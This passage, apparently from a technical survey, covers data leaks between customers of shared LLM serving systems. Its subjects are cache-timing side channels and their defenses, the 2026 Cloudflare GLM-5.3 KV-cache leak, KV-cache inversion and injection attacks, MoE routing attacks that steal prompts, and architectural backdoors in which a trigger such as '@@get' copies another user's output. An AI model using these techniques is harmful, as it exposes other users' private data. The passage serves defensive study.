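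CacheSolidarity can also switch its protection off when the server is so busy that hits and misses take about the same time. The operator sets the threshold. This saves some recomputation, but the check measures only the delay of the request that hits the cache. The step-counting attack in *Where the Savings Go* works under load by watching other requests, so CacheSolidarity may switch its protection off while the server is still vulnerable.

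*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) assumes an attacker who may have many accounts and can flush the cache, but who must guess how a known text continues. This requires trying many different continuations of the same prefix, which honest users of a sensitive prefix rarely do. Mirage counts the new continuations of each sensitive prefix, lets the count decay over time, and acts when it passes a limit. Because Mirage keeps a count for each prefix rather than each account, spreading the guesses over many accounts doesn't help the attacker.

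Once the limit is passed, the engine still uses the cache, but the gateway holds the reply back until it would plausibly have arrived after a cache miss. The gateway delays every token by the same amount, because a late first token followed by a sudden burst would reveal that the reply had been held back. The researchers built Mirage into SGLang and tested it with 500 prompts on three models. Mirage reduced three published attacks almost to random guessing and achieved up to 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches.

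Yan and Zhang acknowledge that Mirage doesn't hide hits during the initial grace period. Someone confirming a single document sends only one request, which is well below the limit. Someone could also send many made-up continuations of a competitor's prompt to slow down replies to the competitor's customers.

### Why a hidden hit saves the customer no time

A cache hit makes the reply faster, and that speed reveals the hit. In the example with the shared preamble, a hit lets the engine answer after about 41 milliseconds instead of 150. To hide the hit, the service has to hold the finished reply for another 109 milliseconds, so the customer waits as long as they would without a cache. The provider still benefits because the GPU can do other work during that time.

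Random delays are a poor compromise. In KVGov's simulation, noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds nearly stopped PROMPTPEEK. But when *Where the Savings Go* applied the same noise to the step-counting attack, the attacker's advantage stayed above 0.98 under load. Cutting the advantage to 0.1 on an idle engine required average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply, at least nine times the time saving they were meant to hide.

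Delaying only the request that hits the cache isn't always enough either, because the step-counting attack detects the hit from other requests in the queue. In *Where the Savings Go*, the attack worked against such defenses on vLLM and SGLang with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99. The paper also proves that in any design that limits the advantage to ε, a customer's gain from text written by k other accounts is at most proportional to kε. With ε = 0, customers gain nothing from other accounts' text, and the provider keeps all the savings.

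### Isonomy's delayed replies

Sun and Xiao published Isonomy in November 2026, the same month as their *Where the Savings Go*. They wanted to separate each request from all others, even within one account. An AI agent may send requests that nobody has reviewed, and hostile text on a web page could instruct it to test what else is in the account's cache. Someone with a stolen key could run the same tests. Salting every request separately would prevent this but end all reuse, so Isonomy keeps one cache for everybody and hides cache hits. Customers can group requests that belong together, such as the turns of a conversation, and requests within a group share the cache openly.

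Isonomy hides only the delay of the request that hits the cache, so it needs a service where the effect on other requests is too small to notice. The researchers tested this on the commercial services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They sent a request with either a very long prompt or a 64-token one, and short requests just before and after it. The middle request's own response time revealed which prompt it carried, with an advantage of 0.79 to 0.997. The response times of the neighbouring requests showed no difference beyond measurement noise, so on the routes they tried, the researchers could not detect the effect that broke other defenses in the laboratory.

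For each hidden hit, Isonomy asks when the reply would have been ready without it. The length of each engine step depends mainly on how many tokens it processes and how much earlier text they draw on. From the queue, Isonomy works out which steps the request would have needed and adds up their predicted lengths to get a time B. It then releases the reply at

max(time the reply is ready, B + γ)

where γ is a random margin. Misses go through the same rule. The margin is necessary because B is only a prediction, and without it an error of a few milliseconds could separate hits from misses.

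In a service with many machines, the gateway prefers to send a request to a machine that already stores its prefix. Without a hit, the request might have gone to another machine with a longer queue. Isonomy therefore calculates B for the machine that the gateway would have chosen without the hidden entry. When the researchers calculated B for the machine that actually served the request, the attack could detect hits again. Sun and Xiao say Mirage's delay has this weakness. Isonomy also reports no cached tokens for a hidden hit and charges the full price, so usage counts don't reveal the hit.

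The researchers ran Isonomy on up to eight L40S GPUs, each with its own copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The attacker's estimated advantage was at most 0.07, compared with up to 0.98 without protection. On the workload where customers mostly reused their own text, Isonomy kept 98.4% of the throughput of full sharing, while separate accounts kept 94.5%. Where customers shared many documents, the figures were 97.7% and 80.2%. Isonomy held hits for an average of 340 milliseconds and misses for 19 milliseconds. The researchers measured these results directly, but for clusters of up to 4,096 machines they relied on simulation and throughput models, which suggest that Isonomy would keep about 85% of the throughput of full sharing.

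Instead of predicting B, an alternative version reserves the computing steps that the cache hit would have skipped. It fills those steps with other customers' work where it can, and releases the reply when they end. When every request was isolated, there was often no suitable work. On one workload, 39% of all the tokens the engine computed were dummy tokens, and throughput was lower than with separate accounts.

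In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, how long a step takes also depends on what the text says. On one such model, this alternative version at first exposed cache hits with an advantage of 0.71 to 0.87. After the researchers adjusted both versions to account for content, the advantage was at most 0.034.

Isonomy's protection still depends on a cache hit having no noticeable effect on other requests. Tests in the autumn of 2026 found no such effect on particular routes and models of the commercial services, but a provider would have to repeat them whenever its scheduling or traffic changed. A company running a single engine for its own departments would probably fail, because its setup is close to the laboratory setting where the step-counting attack succeeded. It would do better to give each department its own salt.

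## The Cloudflare leak of 2026: one customer's text in another's reply

Between August 27 and September 9, 2026, 155 replies from the model GLM-5.3 at Cloudflare contained data from other customers' requests because the engine read the wrong memory. Salts and delayed replies don't prevent this error, since they control which stored text an engine reuses on purpose. Nobody had to guess a prompt or time a reply to get the data.

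Cloudflare's hosting service, Workers AI, offers GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (October 26, 2026) attributes the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang. Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) and Cornelißen's German article *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026) discuss that report and explain the failure in detail.

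### A rejected prompt that kept going

Cloudflare runs prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs. Chen and colleagues report that after it split them, the 90th-percentile time per token fell from about 100 milliseconds to between 20 and 30. But each prompt now needs memory in two places, because the prefill machine computes the KV cache and then copies it to a decode machine.

Cloudflare gave GLM-5.3 a context window (the most text it can handle at once) of 1,048,576 tokens, but the prefill machines had room for only 681,280, about 65%. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer*, from August 3, suggests why. With the earlier GLM-5.2, the company compressed the weights on its decode machines from 705 to 421 gigabytes but kept the larger version for prefill, where compression slowed the work. It also described storing the cache in 8-bit numbers for decode and 16-bit numbers for prefill. If Cloudflare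 set up GLM-5.3 the same way, the prefill machines had less free memory than the decode machines and needed twice as much per token.

Cloudflare knew about the gap before the launch but expected SGLang to refuse any prompt that didn't fit. SGLang did mark such prompts as rejected, but it didn't stop processing them. Suppose a customer sends 700,000 tokens and each page of memory (SGLang's equivalent of vLLM's blocks) holds 64:

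1. The decode machine reserves 10,938 pages for the prompt's cache.
2. The prefill machine has too little room, so SGLang marks the request as rejected and replaces the prompt with a one-token placeholder.
3. A later check tests whether the request has finished, but not whether SGLang rejected it, so the request continues.
4. The prefill machine writes one page, for the placeholder.
5. The decode machine reads all 10,938 reserved pages and generates a reply.

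The other 10,937 pages still contained whatever earlier requests had left. Inference engines commonly save time by not clearing pages, since new data normally overwrites the old, but in this case no new data arrived. The customer received a fluent reply and HTTP status 200, the web's code for success.

All the customers who received such replies had sent more than 681,280 tokens, but the customers whose data leaked could have sent prompts of any length, as long as they had used the same model shortly before. The figure of 155 is therefore the number of replies, not the number of customers whose data leaked, and one reply could draw on data left over from several customers.

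A separate salt for each tenant wouldn't have prevented this, because the decode machine used the page numbers it had reserved without looking up any hash.

Cloudflare's tests before the launch covered status codes, streaming and speed, but not whether the replies were correct, so an overlong prompt could pass them all. A better test would put a random phrase near the start of a 700,000-token prompt and ask the model to repeat it. GLM-5.3 would have failed because the prompt never reached it. To look for a leak directly, a tester could fill the memory with a canary phrase from one account, then search for it in replies to overlong prompts from another.

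### How stored numbers become readable text

The leftover pages contained keys and values, not words. To generate each token, a model computes a query vector q, compares it with every stored key kᵢ, and uses the results to weight the stored values vᵢ:

output = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here d is the length of a key. Nothing in the formula depends on who sent the text behind a key. If the pages contain the cache of another customer's contract, the model treats the contract as part of the current conversation and may summarize or quote it.

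Someone who copied the raw numbers out of memory could also recover the text. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) demonstrates three ways to do so. The simplest to follow uses the model's first layer, where a typical key has the form

k = R × W × x

The vector x represents the token, W is a matrix from the model's weights, and R is a rotation that encodes the token's position. With an open model, anyone can download W and the vector for every token. If W has an inverse, the attacker can calculate x directly from k, which is called an inversion attack.

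Many models use a W that reduces the vector's dimensions and so has no inverse. The attacker can instead compute the key for every token in the vocabulary and see which one matches. The paper calls this a collision attack. In deeper layers, a key also depends on the text before it, so the attacker has to recover the tokens from left to right. Unlike with PROMPTPEEK, the attacker can test every guess on their own computer, where the provider can't detect it.

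In the third method, an injection attack, the attacker adds an instruction to the stolen cache, such as a request to repeat the earlier text, and lets the model continue. The Cloudflare leak resembled this because the model generated its reply from other people's caches, though no attacker had arranged it.

The paper's proposed defense, KV-Cloak, scrambles the cache with secret matrices that the engine can reverse. In a simplified version, the engine stores Mk in place of k and multiplies each query by the inverse transpose of M. The comparison then gives the same result as before:

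(M⁻ᵀq)·(Mk) = q·k

A thief without the secret M gets only scrambled numbers, and the paper reports almost no loss of accuracy. At Cloudflare, however, the engine itself read the leftover pages. If the whole server had used one secret, the engine would have unscrambled them as usual. The secret would have to differ for each customer or each request to make another customer's leftover pages unreadable.

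### From the first bug report to disclosure

The bug was public before Cloudflare launched the model. The main dates in 2026 were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 6 | An SGLang user reports that aborted prefill requests make decode generate garbage |
| August 27 | Cloudflare launches GLM-5.3 with too small a prefill pool |
| September 8 | Gadi Evron, of the security company Knostic, reports the leak to Cloudflare |
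| September 9 | Cloudflare withdraws the model at 14:00 UTC and restores it at 19:40 |
| October 19 | The SGLang team releases version 0.5.22, with fixes |
| October 26 | Cloudflare and the SGLang team publish their accounts |

The July report described the problem as nonsense in the output, not as a data leak. But in a shared engine, nonsense can be a sign of a security fault. If a model reads memory that its own prompt didn't fill, the contents came from somewhere else, and chance may determine whether the output is gibberish or another customer's contract.

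Evron's report arrived late on September 8 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Cloudflare declared an incident the next day and reproduced the leak within 25 minutes, but the model stayed available to customers for at least 14 hours after the report. Before restoring it, Cloudflare corrected the configuration and installed a patched engine. Cloudflare says that no other model on Workers AI was affected and that it found no evidence of deliberate exploitation. According to Cornelißen, the affected requests looked like normal work with long texts.

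On its status page, Cloudflare called the September incident "increased errors" and did not mention exposed data, as Digital Matters points out. The full account came almost seven weeks later. Cloudflare had good reason to withhold the technical details until a fix was available, because many other companies use the same engine. LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026) says the engine runs in production on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. But that doesn't justify keeping the leak from the people whose data it exposed. Both Digital Matters and Cornelißen note that Cloudflare's report doesn't say whether the company contacted them. Cloudflare may have had trouble identifying them, since it is hard to establish whose text was in a page two weeks ago if the engine doesn't track which tenant sent a request.

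### Writes that arrive too late

The SGLang team's own post, *SGLang security update: improving request isolation*, describes a class of related faults. According to Cornelißen's summary, if a request stops while the prefill machine is still sending data, the data that arrives late can be written into another request's cache.

Documentation from Nvidia shows how this could happen. The decode machine reserves pages of memory and sends their numbers to the prefill machine, which processes the prompt and writes the results into those pages by remote direct memory access (RDMA). RDMA lets one computer write into another's memory over the network without involving the other's processor. Meanwhile, the decode machine keeps checking whether the data has arrived.

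Suppose the travel agency's request reserves pages 40 to 164. The traveller closes the browser, so the decode machine cancels the request and reassigns the pages to a request from a bank's customer. If the prefill machine hasn't yet received the cancellation, it writes the traveller's conversation into pages that now belong to the bank's request. The bank's customer may see the traveller's text, and part of the bank's prompt is overwritten.

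A "use-after-free" is a bug in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. The SGLang team calls this one a "distributed use-after-free" because it involves two machines. It affected default configurations from the 0.4 series (early 2025) if they ran prefill and decode on separate servers and used Mooncake, NIXL or MORI to transfer data between them. Version 0.5.21 protects Mooncake and NIXL by default, and protection for MORI requires 0.5.22. Some corrections appear only in 0.5.23, and older series don't receive the fixes.

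The risk also depends on which machine starts the transfer. According to llm-d, an open-source project for running inference engines on many machines, the prefill machine pushes the cache to the decode machine in SGLang, while in vLLM the decode machine pulls it. When the decode machine pulls the cache into its own memory, it can track which transfers are still under way. The risk is instead that the prefill machine might reuse its pages before the decode machine has fetched them.

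By default, SGLang also reserves the destination pages before prefill finishes, and prefill can take a long time with a large prompt. SGLang's *PD Disaggregation* describes an option to reserve them only after prefill. The project offers this option to save memory, not for security, but it also leaves fewer canceled requests with pages waiting for data. It doesn't protect a request that stops during the transfer.

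Z.ai had found a similar fault in its own service for GLM-5. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a summary of the company's account, reports that people using the model for programming complained of garbled text, repetition and rare characters. Z.ai's engineers couldn't reproduce these errors in a standard setup. They succeeded only after they imitated live conditions by changing the ratio of prefill to decode machines and raising the load. Even then, three to five requests in 10,000 went wrong.

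To find bad replies automatically, the engineers monitored speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. When the cache didn't match the text, the model accepted unusually few drafted tokens. Z.ai now stops a reply if, after 128 tokens, the model is accepting fewer than 1.4 at a time. It also stops replies with an acceptance rate above 96%, a sign of repetition. This kind of monitor works for garbled output, but it might not have caught Cloudflare's leak, because those replies were fluent.

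The main cause was the same kind of late write that the SGLang team described. In Z.ai's fix, the decode machine notifies the prefill machine when it cancels a request, and doesn't reuse the memory until the prefill machine confirms that it has either sent nothing or finished sending. This leaves some memory idle in the meantime. A second bug was closer to Cloudflare's. When the engine moved stored cache data back into GPU memory, it could start computing before all the data had arrived, so Z.ai made it wait for the transfer to finish.

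The first fix reportedly cut the share of faulty requests from over 0.001% to below 0.0003%. These rates are far lower than those in the stress test and may not be comparable with them. The service handles hundreds of millions of programming requests a day, and a rate of 0.0003% would mean 300 faulty requests in every 100 million. Z.ai treated the fault as a problem of output quality, and the summary includes no report of a customer seeing another's text. But a late write brings in data from a different request, so some of the garbled replies could have contained fragments of that data.

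### What each safeguard would have caught

The simplest safeguard against Cloudflare's leak is to keep the engine from starting if the memory pool is smaller than the context window. Cloudflare now checks this before each deployment and has enlarged the prefill pool to about 2.04 million tokens, roughly twice the window. Cornelißen advises other operators to repeat the check after any change to the weights, their compression or the way the model is divided among GPUs, because each can change how much memory is left.

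SGLang has started to adopt this principle more generally. Version 1.0, released on December 4, 2026, rejects some settings that earlier versions ignored or adjusted with only a warning. LMSYS now considers it a bug if the engine silently overrides a setting. However, the example LMSYS gives involves speculative decoding, and LMSYS doesn't say whether the engine now refuses to start when the context window is larger than the pool.

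A check at startup can't catch bookkeeping errors that happen later, so Cloudflare also had SGLang patched to reject overlong requests before any data moves between machines.

Clearing each page before giving it to a new request would have kept other customers' text out of the 155 replies. The model would have read zeros in place of the missing prompt, so the customer would still have received a wrong answer marked as a success. To keep the benefit of prefix caching, the engine would have to clear pages when it reassigns them, not when a reply ends. An H100 can write about 3.35 terabytes per second at best, so clearing the 100 megabytes of the travel agency's prompt would take at least 0.03 milliseconds. It would take longer in practice because the pages are scattered and the GPU is busy with other requests. Clearing also doesn't prevent a late write, which arrives after the engine has reassigned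 the page.

Cloudflare had announced another safeguard, page tags, less than a month before the launch. Every page carries a tag that changes whenever the engine reassigns the page, and the server records which pages and tags each request should have. If page 40 had tag 7 when the agency's request received it and has tag 8 now, the page is no longer assigned to that request. Before decode reads the cache, the server compares the recorded tags with the current ones and aborts the request if they differ.

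Cloudflare measured the slowdown with prompts of 8,192 tokens and replies of 1,000. Throughput fell by 0.4% to 0.8%, and the slowest replies took up to 0.8% longer. The test ran at most eight requests at a time, but Cloudflare says hundreds can share a cache. Operators must turn the tags on for each deployment. Cornelißen's account of the leak doesn't mention the tags, so it is unclear whether they were on for GLM-5.3.

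The tags probably wouldn't have stopped the leak anyway. The decode machine was reading pages it had reserved for that request, so the tags would have matched. As Cloudflare describes it, a tag shows who owns a page but not whether anyone has filled it. The check would also miss a late write, which changes a page's contents but not its tag. The tags protect against a different error, in which a request uses an outdated or incorrect page number and reaches memory that belongs to someone else.

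A checksum, a short number calculated from a block of data, tests the contents instead. SGLang has an option that makes the decode machine compare a checksum of the cache it received with one from the prefill machine. This would have exposed the Cloudflare fault only if the decode machine's checksum covered all the pages it was about to read, because a checksum of just the single page that prefill sent would have matched. A late write causes a mismatch only if it arrives before the comparison. The option is off by default because of the extra work, and it doesn't yet support every type of model.

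## When requests from different customers are computed together

At Cloudflare, the leaked data came from requests that had already finished. Requests in the same batch can also affect one another while the GPU is computing them, although in most models the arithmetic rules this out. If a table X holds one row of numbers for each token in the batch, a layer multiplies the table by its weights W, and

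row i of XW = (row i of X) × W

The bank customer's rows therefore have no influence on the traveller's, whatever the weights are. Attention combines only tokens from the same request. Each user's output depends only on that user's input, a property security researchers call non-interference.

Requests computed together stay independent only when each has its own prompt. To save money, a company may put several users' questions into a single prompt, a practice called batch prompting. The model's attention then connects the questions, and *Efficient but Vulnerable* (2025) shows that an instruction hidden in one can change the answers to the others.

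### How one customer's tokens displace another's

In some models, tokens compete for space in small networks called experts. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many experts and a router, which scores every token against every expert and usually sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. Models such as DeepSeek-V3 therefore use only a small part of their parameters for each token.

Some experts are more popular than others, so a designer may limit how many tokens each expert accepts from a batch. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give a common formula. If each token goes to k of n experts, then

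capacity = k × C × (tokens in the batch) / n

where C sets the amount of slack. Suppose a batch contains two tokens from the travel agency, "flight" and "Rome", and two from the bank, "loan" and "rate". There are two experts, each token goes to one of them, and C is 1, so each expert accepts 1 × 1 × 4 / 2 = 2 tokens. All four tokens score highest with expert 1. If the router assigns places in batch order, "flight" and "Rome" fill expert 1, and "loan" and "rate" skip it and pass to the next layer unchanged. Had the bank's request come first, the agency's tokens would have missed out.

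Hayes and colleagues tested whether this could change an answer. They put the prompt "Solve the following equation: 1+1=" last in a batch of eight and let an attacker control the other seven requests. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, and added a capacity limit because it has none by default. Once the attacker's tokens had filled one expert, the most likely answer changed from 2 to 1. Before the attack, 2 was only slightly more likely than 1, at about 26% against 20%. The attack failed when each expert could accept at least half of the batch.

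### Reading a prompt from a tie

*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates an attack that uses displacement to read another user's prompt. The attack needs expert-choice routing, in which each expert ranks all the tokens in the batch and takes the highest-scoring ones, up to its capacity.

Suppose the victim's message is "cat", split into letters, and the attacker already knows that it begins "ca". The attacker adds a probe to the batch, consisting of "ca" and a guess at the next letter, along with filler text that takes all but one of an expert's places. The guess and the victim's third letter now compete for the last place. If the guess is "r", the two letters normally get different scores, and the higher one wins wherever it stands in the batch. If the guess is "t", the probe matches the message up to that point and the scores are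 equal, so the software breaks the tie by position. The attacker sends the batch twice, with the probe before the message and then after it, to see whether the expert processes the guess:

| Score of the guess | Probe before the message | Probe after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the victim's letter | Processed | Processed |
| Lower than the victim's letter | Dropped | Dropped |
| Equal (correct guess) | Processed | Dropped |

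The attacker can't observe the expert directly, so they compare the probabilities in their own output with those from a local copy of the model, which they run with different combinations of experts switched off.

Yona and colleagues used the 1,000 most common English words as secret messages and recovered 996 of them in full, with up to about 100 queries per letter on average. An attacker who already had a guess at the whole message could check it with two queries.

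But the researchers made the attack much easier than it would be in practice. They used only the first two blocks of Mixtral, switched the model to expert-choice routing, rounded some of its numbers to produce ties, and limited each guess to one of 27 characters. With Mixtral's full vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the attack would need about 1,200 times as many queries. Adding layers would increase the work on the local copy even more, since two layers of eight experts allow 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations, and ten layers would allow 2⁸⁰.

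The attacker must also control the order of the batch, and the victim's message must be in the same batch as the attacker's for every query. Yona and colleagues say the attack is not currently feasible against real systems.

### Which models route this way

Few deployed language models seem to meet these conditions. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing models often process every token, no matter how many go to the same expert. Mixtral does this by default. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026) says that DeepSeek-V3's reported setup instead copies its busiest experts to share their load. It spreads 256 experts over 320 GPUs, which leaves 64 for the extra copies. Outsiders can't inspect the routing in closed models such as Gemini 3 Pro, which also uses experts.

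Expert-choice routing also works poorly for ordinary text generation, because an expert can't rank all the tokens in a text before the model has written them. This matters less for diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once, and *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes it for them. That could expose customers to one another if each expert chooses from the whole batch rather than from one user's tokens.

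Capacity limits could return because they increase speed. A layer has to wait for its busiest expert, and He et al. measured one expert with more than seven times the average load. Dropping the excess tokens in OLMoE made the expert layers 30% faster and reduced the model's performance by 0.9%. Their best method drops the tokens with the lowest scores, so batch order no longer matters, but a customer's token can still be dropped in favor of another customer's.

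Even if no expert drops a token, the routing reveals a lot about the text. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* describes a program that recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from only the list of experts each token went to. An operator who logs routing choices should protect those logs as carefully as the prompts.

### Models altered to copy between requests

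Someone who can change a model's architecture doesn't need ties. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) altered the computation graph, the list of operations a model performs on its inputs. An attacker might do this while converting a popular model to another format, then upload the result to a public site such as Hugging Face.

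In one version, the attacker starts a prompt with "@@get". The added operations sum some of the keys in the first attention layer and compare the total with a stored constant. If the two match, the graph copies another user's output into the attacker's place in the batch. A "set" version replaces the victim's output with the attacker's. Together, the two versions add 19 operations to a graph of more than 4,000 operations, and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss them, because no test prompt contains the secret trigger.

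Copying the output gives the attacker only the victim's reply. A "steer" version of the attack also reveals the question, by shifting the model's internal numbers so that the reply repeats it. With the best choice of layer and wording, this worked on 93% to 100% of test prompts, depending on the model. The attacker can't choose whose request shares the batch, so the method suits indiscriminate eavesdropping better than spying on one person.

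As a defense, Küchler and colleagues propose a check that an operator runs once, before deployment. It gives each user in the batch a number and tracks which users' data could have influenced every value in the graph. A complete list of users for each value would take up too much memory, so the check stores only the lowest and highest user numbers. When an operation combines two values, their labels combine as

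(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d))

User 1's input starts with the label (1, 1) and user 2's with (2, 2). The model's weights get the neutral label (∞, −∞), so multiplying user 1's data by a weight leaves the label at (1, 1). Adding data from both users gives (1, 2). No later operation can turn this back into (1, 1), because a label's minimum never rises and its maximum never falls. The graph is safe if every value in each user's output has that user's starting label. The copying operation fails the check even if nobody types the trigger, because the check follows every path the data could take.

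The researchers ran the check on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 safe, found leakage between users in 269, and reached neither result for the other 1,050. The check needs fixed sizes for all data and a rule for every operation, and not every file can meet those requirements.

All 269 leaks were unintentional and came from dynamic quantization, a common way to save computation. It rounds numbers to 256 levels spread between the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. If those values are −1 and 1, the levels are about 0.008 apart, and 0.13 stays roughly 0.13. If another customer's request contains the value 50, the levels are 0.2 apart, and 0.13 becomes 0.2. The other customer's data has changed the calculation, though an attacker would probably find this hard to exploit.

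Each proof covers a single set of input sizes, so a backdoor that activates only at other sizes could go undetected. The check also works only on models in the ONNX format, a standard for storing computation graphs, and its proofs hold only if the software running the graph is correct.

vLLM violated that last assumption until the summer of 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a bug that could give one user part or all of another user's result from the same batch. To find a row of data, a GPU program multiplied the row's number by 2d, where d is a width set by the model, and the product could become too large for the space reserved for it. Suppose the program keeps 32 bits and d is 16,384. For row 131,072, the product is exactly 2³², which wraps around to 0, so the program reads the first row in the batch. A check of the graph would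 find nothing wrong, because the graph asks for the correct row.

The bug affected vLLM versions before 0.27.0. Red Hat's *Bug 2515383 (CVE-2026-73558)* (2026) rates it as medium, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) notes that a proof of concept exists. None of the three records mentions an actual victim.

### Many adapters on one base model

With a separate adapter for each tenant, requests in one batch need different weights. An operator could merge each adapter into the base model, but *CaraServe* (2024) points out that this requires a full copy of the base for every adapter. Multi-tenant systems keep them apart instead. If row i belongs to a request that names adapter t, the engine computes

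yᵢ = xᵢW + xᵢAₜBₜ

The tenants share the multiplication by W, which is most of the computation, while each adapter has its own Aₜ and Bₜ. *Punica* (2023) introduced a GPU program that applies many adapters to different rows of the same batch. S-LoRA, a similar system, stores adapters and the KV cache in one pool of GPU memory and can serve thousands of adapters at once, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025). SGLang uses techniques from both.

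Here the engine does need something that stands for the tenant, namely the number t. If t is wrong, a bank's customer gets a reply shaped by a hospital's adapter, which may have memorized some of the hospital's data. The gateway must check that the customer may use adapter t, since the engine simply applies the adapter that the request names. (Attackers can also steal adapters through loose cloud permissions, without going near a batch.)

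The keys and values in the KV cache also depend on the adapter, so the same text produces different numbers under different adapters. An engine that reused them across adapters would give wrong answers and might reveal something about the other tenant's adapter. vLLM prevents this by including the adapter's ID in its block hashes, and SGLang's cache key has an extra field for the same purpose, according to *SGLang RadixCache & Memory Management*. In June 2025, an example in SGLang's *LoRA Serving* still avoided the problem by turning off prefix caching. An adapter's ID doesn't separate two tenants who use the same adapter, so they still need different cache salts.

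IDs keep tenants' adapters apart only if they are unique. vLLM's documentation requires a different number for each adapter but says that this is "currently not enforced", and the code treats two adapters with the same name as equal. If two tenants upload adapters called "support", and the operator gives the engine that name and the same number for both, one tenant's requests could run with the other's adapter. An operator can avoid this by assigning the numbers centrally and putting the tenant's ID in the name.

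Some newer designs share more of the cache. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model* (2025) uses adapters that take effect only from a certain point in the text. Before that point, the keys and values are the same as the base model's, so the system changes vLLM's hashing to let the base model and the adapters reuse them. This saves computation, but the adapter's ID no longer separates tenants' cache entries for the text before that point.

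Zhao, Zhao and colleagues looked for mix-ups by sending vLLM and SGLang many overlapping requests with varied timing (*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, 2026). In SGLang, a burst of valid requests for the base model and two adapters made the scheduler's list of active adapters differ from those in memory. A built-in check detected the invalid batch and the server crashed, so customers would have lost service but would not have received replies from the wrong adapter.

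The researchers also found seven faults that corrupted stored data or broke isolation, and the engines' developers confirmed all seven. One fault made a model answer a simple arithmetic problem with 63 instead of 87 when a certain kind of request ran alongside the problem. Changing the text of the interfering request did not change the wrong answers. The fault corrupted other users' answers, but this test gave no sign that it leaked the request's text to them.

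### Telling rounding errors from leaks

A model's reply can also change with the batch for a harmless reason. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that engines choose their GPU programs, called kernels, according to the batch, and two kernels may round the same sum differently. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the reply then changes too.

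*Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes this as an effect of the engine's arithmetic and says that no evidence passes from one request to another. That is fair when the rounding depends only on how many tokens the engine processes together. An operator could test for a leak by keeping the number and position of all tokens fixed and changing only the text of the other requests. In an ordinary model, the reply should stay identical to the last bit. In a mixture-of-experts model, the text of the other requests also determines how many tokens each expert receives, which can change the rounding slightly even without a leak.

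Zhao and colleagues use a rougher test. They replay a suspicious request under controlled conditions and find the first token that differs. If the original token was nearly as likely as the new one, they attribute the change to rounding. A large gap in likelihood suggests that the engine used the wrong data. The rule prevents false alarms, but a leak so weak that it only changes the choice between almost equally likely tokens would be mistaken for rounding.

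### What the remedies cost

Batch-invariant kernels give a request exactly the same result whatever else is in the batch. They used to be slow. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single request that needed them cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. Xin and colleagues report that their newer design takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard engines, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' own deterministic modes. These kernels don't stop a graph from copying rows or an engine from picking the wrong adapter, but they make such faults easier to find because rounding no longer explains a change in the reply.

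Removing capacity limits stops displacement completely, but the batch then has to wait for busy experts. Hayes and colleagues also stopped their own attack by shuffling the batch, but they don't consider this a guarantee. An operator could instead keep the limits and apply them separately to each tenant's tokens, though a tenant with few tokens in the batch would have little room to send many of them to the same expert.

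Putting only one tenant in each batch protects against all the leaks between tenants described here, including altered graphs and vLLM's overflow, provided the engine keeps no data from one batch to the next. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) goes further and gives each private adapter its own base model in a separate trusted execution environment. Using separate batches loses little efficiency when a tenant has enough traffic to fill them, but the provider would lose most of the benefit of batching if many tenants each sent only an occasional request.

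A company that mainly wants to hide its adapter from the host can keep the adapter and the KV cache on its own machine. In *Symbiosis* (2025), the host computes only the shared part, xW. The host could still work out the adapter by watching the numbers that go in and out, so the tenant adds noise n to its input and later subtracts the noise's effect, which it has obtained in advance:

(x + n)W − nW = xW

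The tenant has to change the noise from time to time so that the host can't work it out, and the numbers have to cross the network at every layer that uses the host's weights.

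## Customer-supplied models that broke into shared platforms

An altered computation graph can copy data between the requests in a batch. A model file that runs code is more dangerous, because the code can do anything that the program loading it can do, such as reading passwords or contacting other machines. Many hosting platforms load model files that customers upload. In 2024, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz described how they had used their own models and training jobs to get into the internal systems of three such platforms.

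### Why loading a model can run code

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, is the best-known cause of these break-ins. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, some of which make Python import and call a named function. PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, uses this to restore a model's weights. The file names a function that builds a table and supplies the numbers and dimensions. But the format also allows other functions, including ones that start programs, and Python calls them while loading the file, before anyone uses the model to make a prediction.

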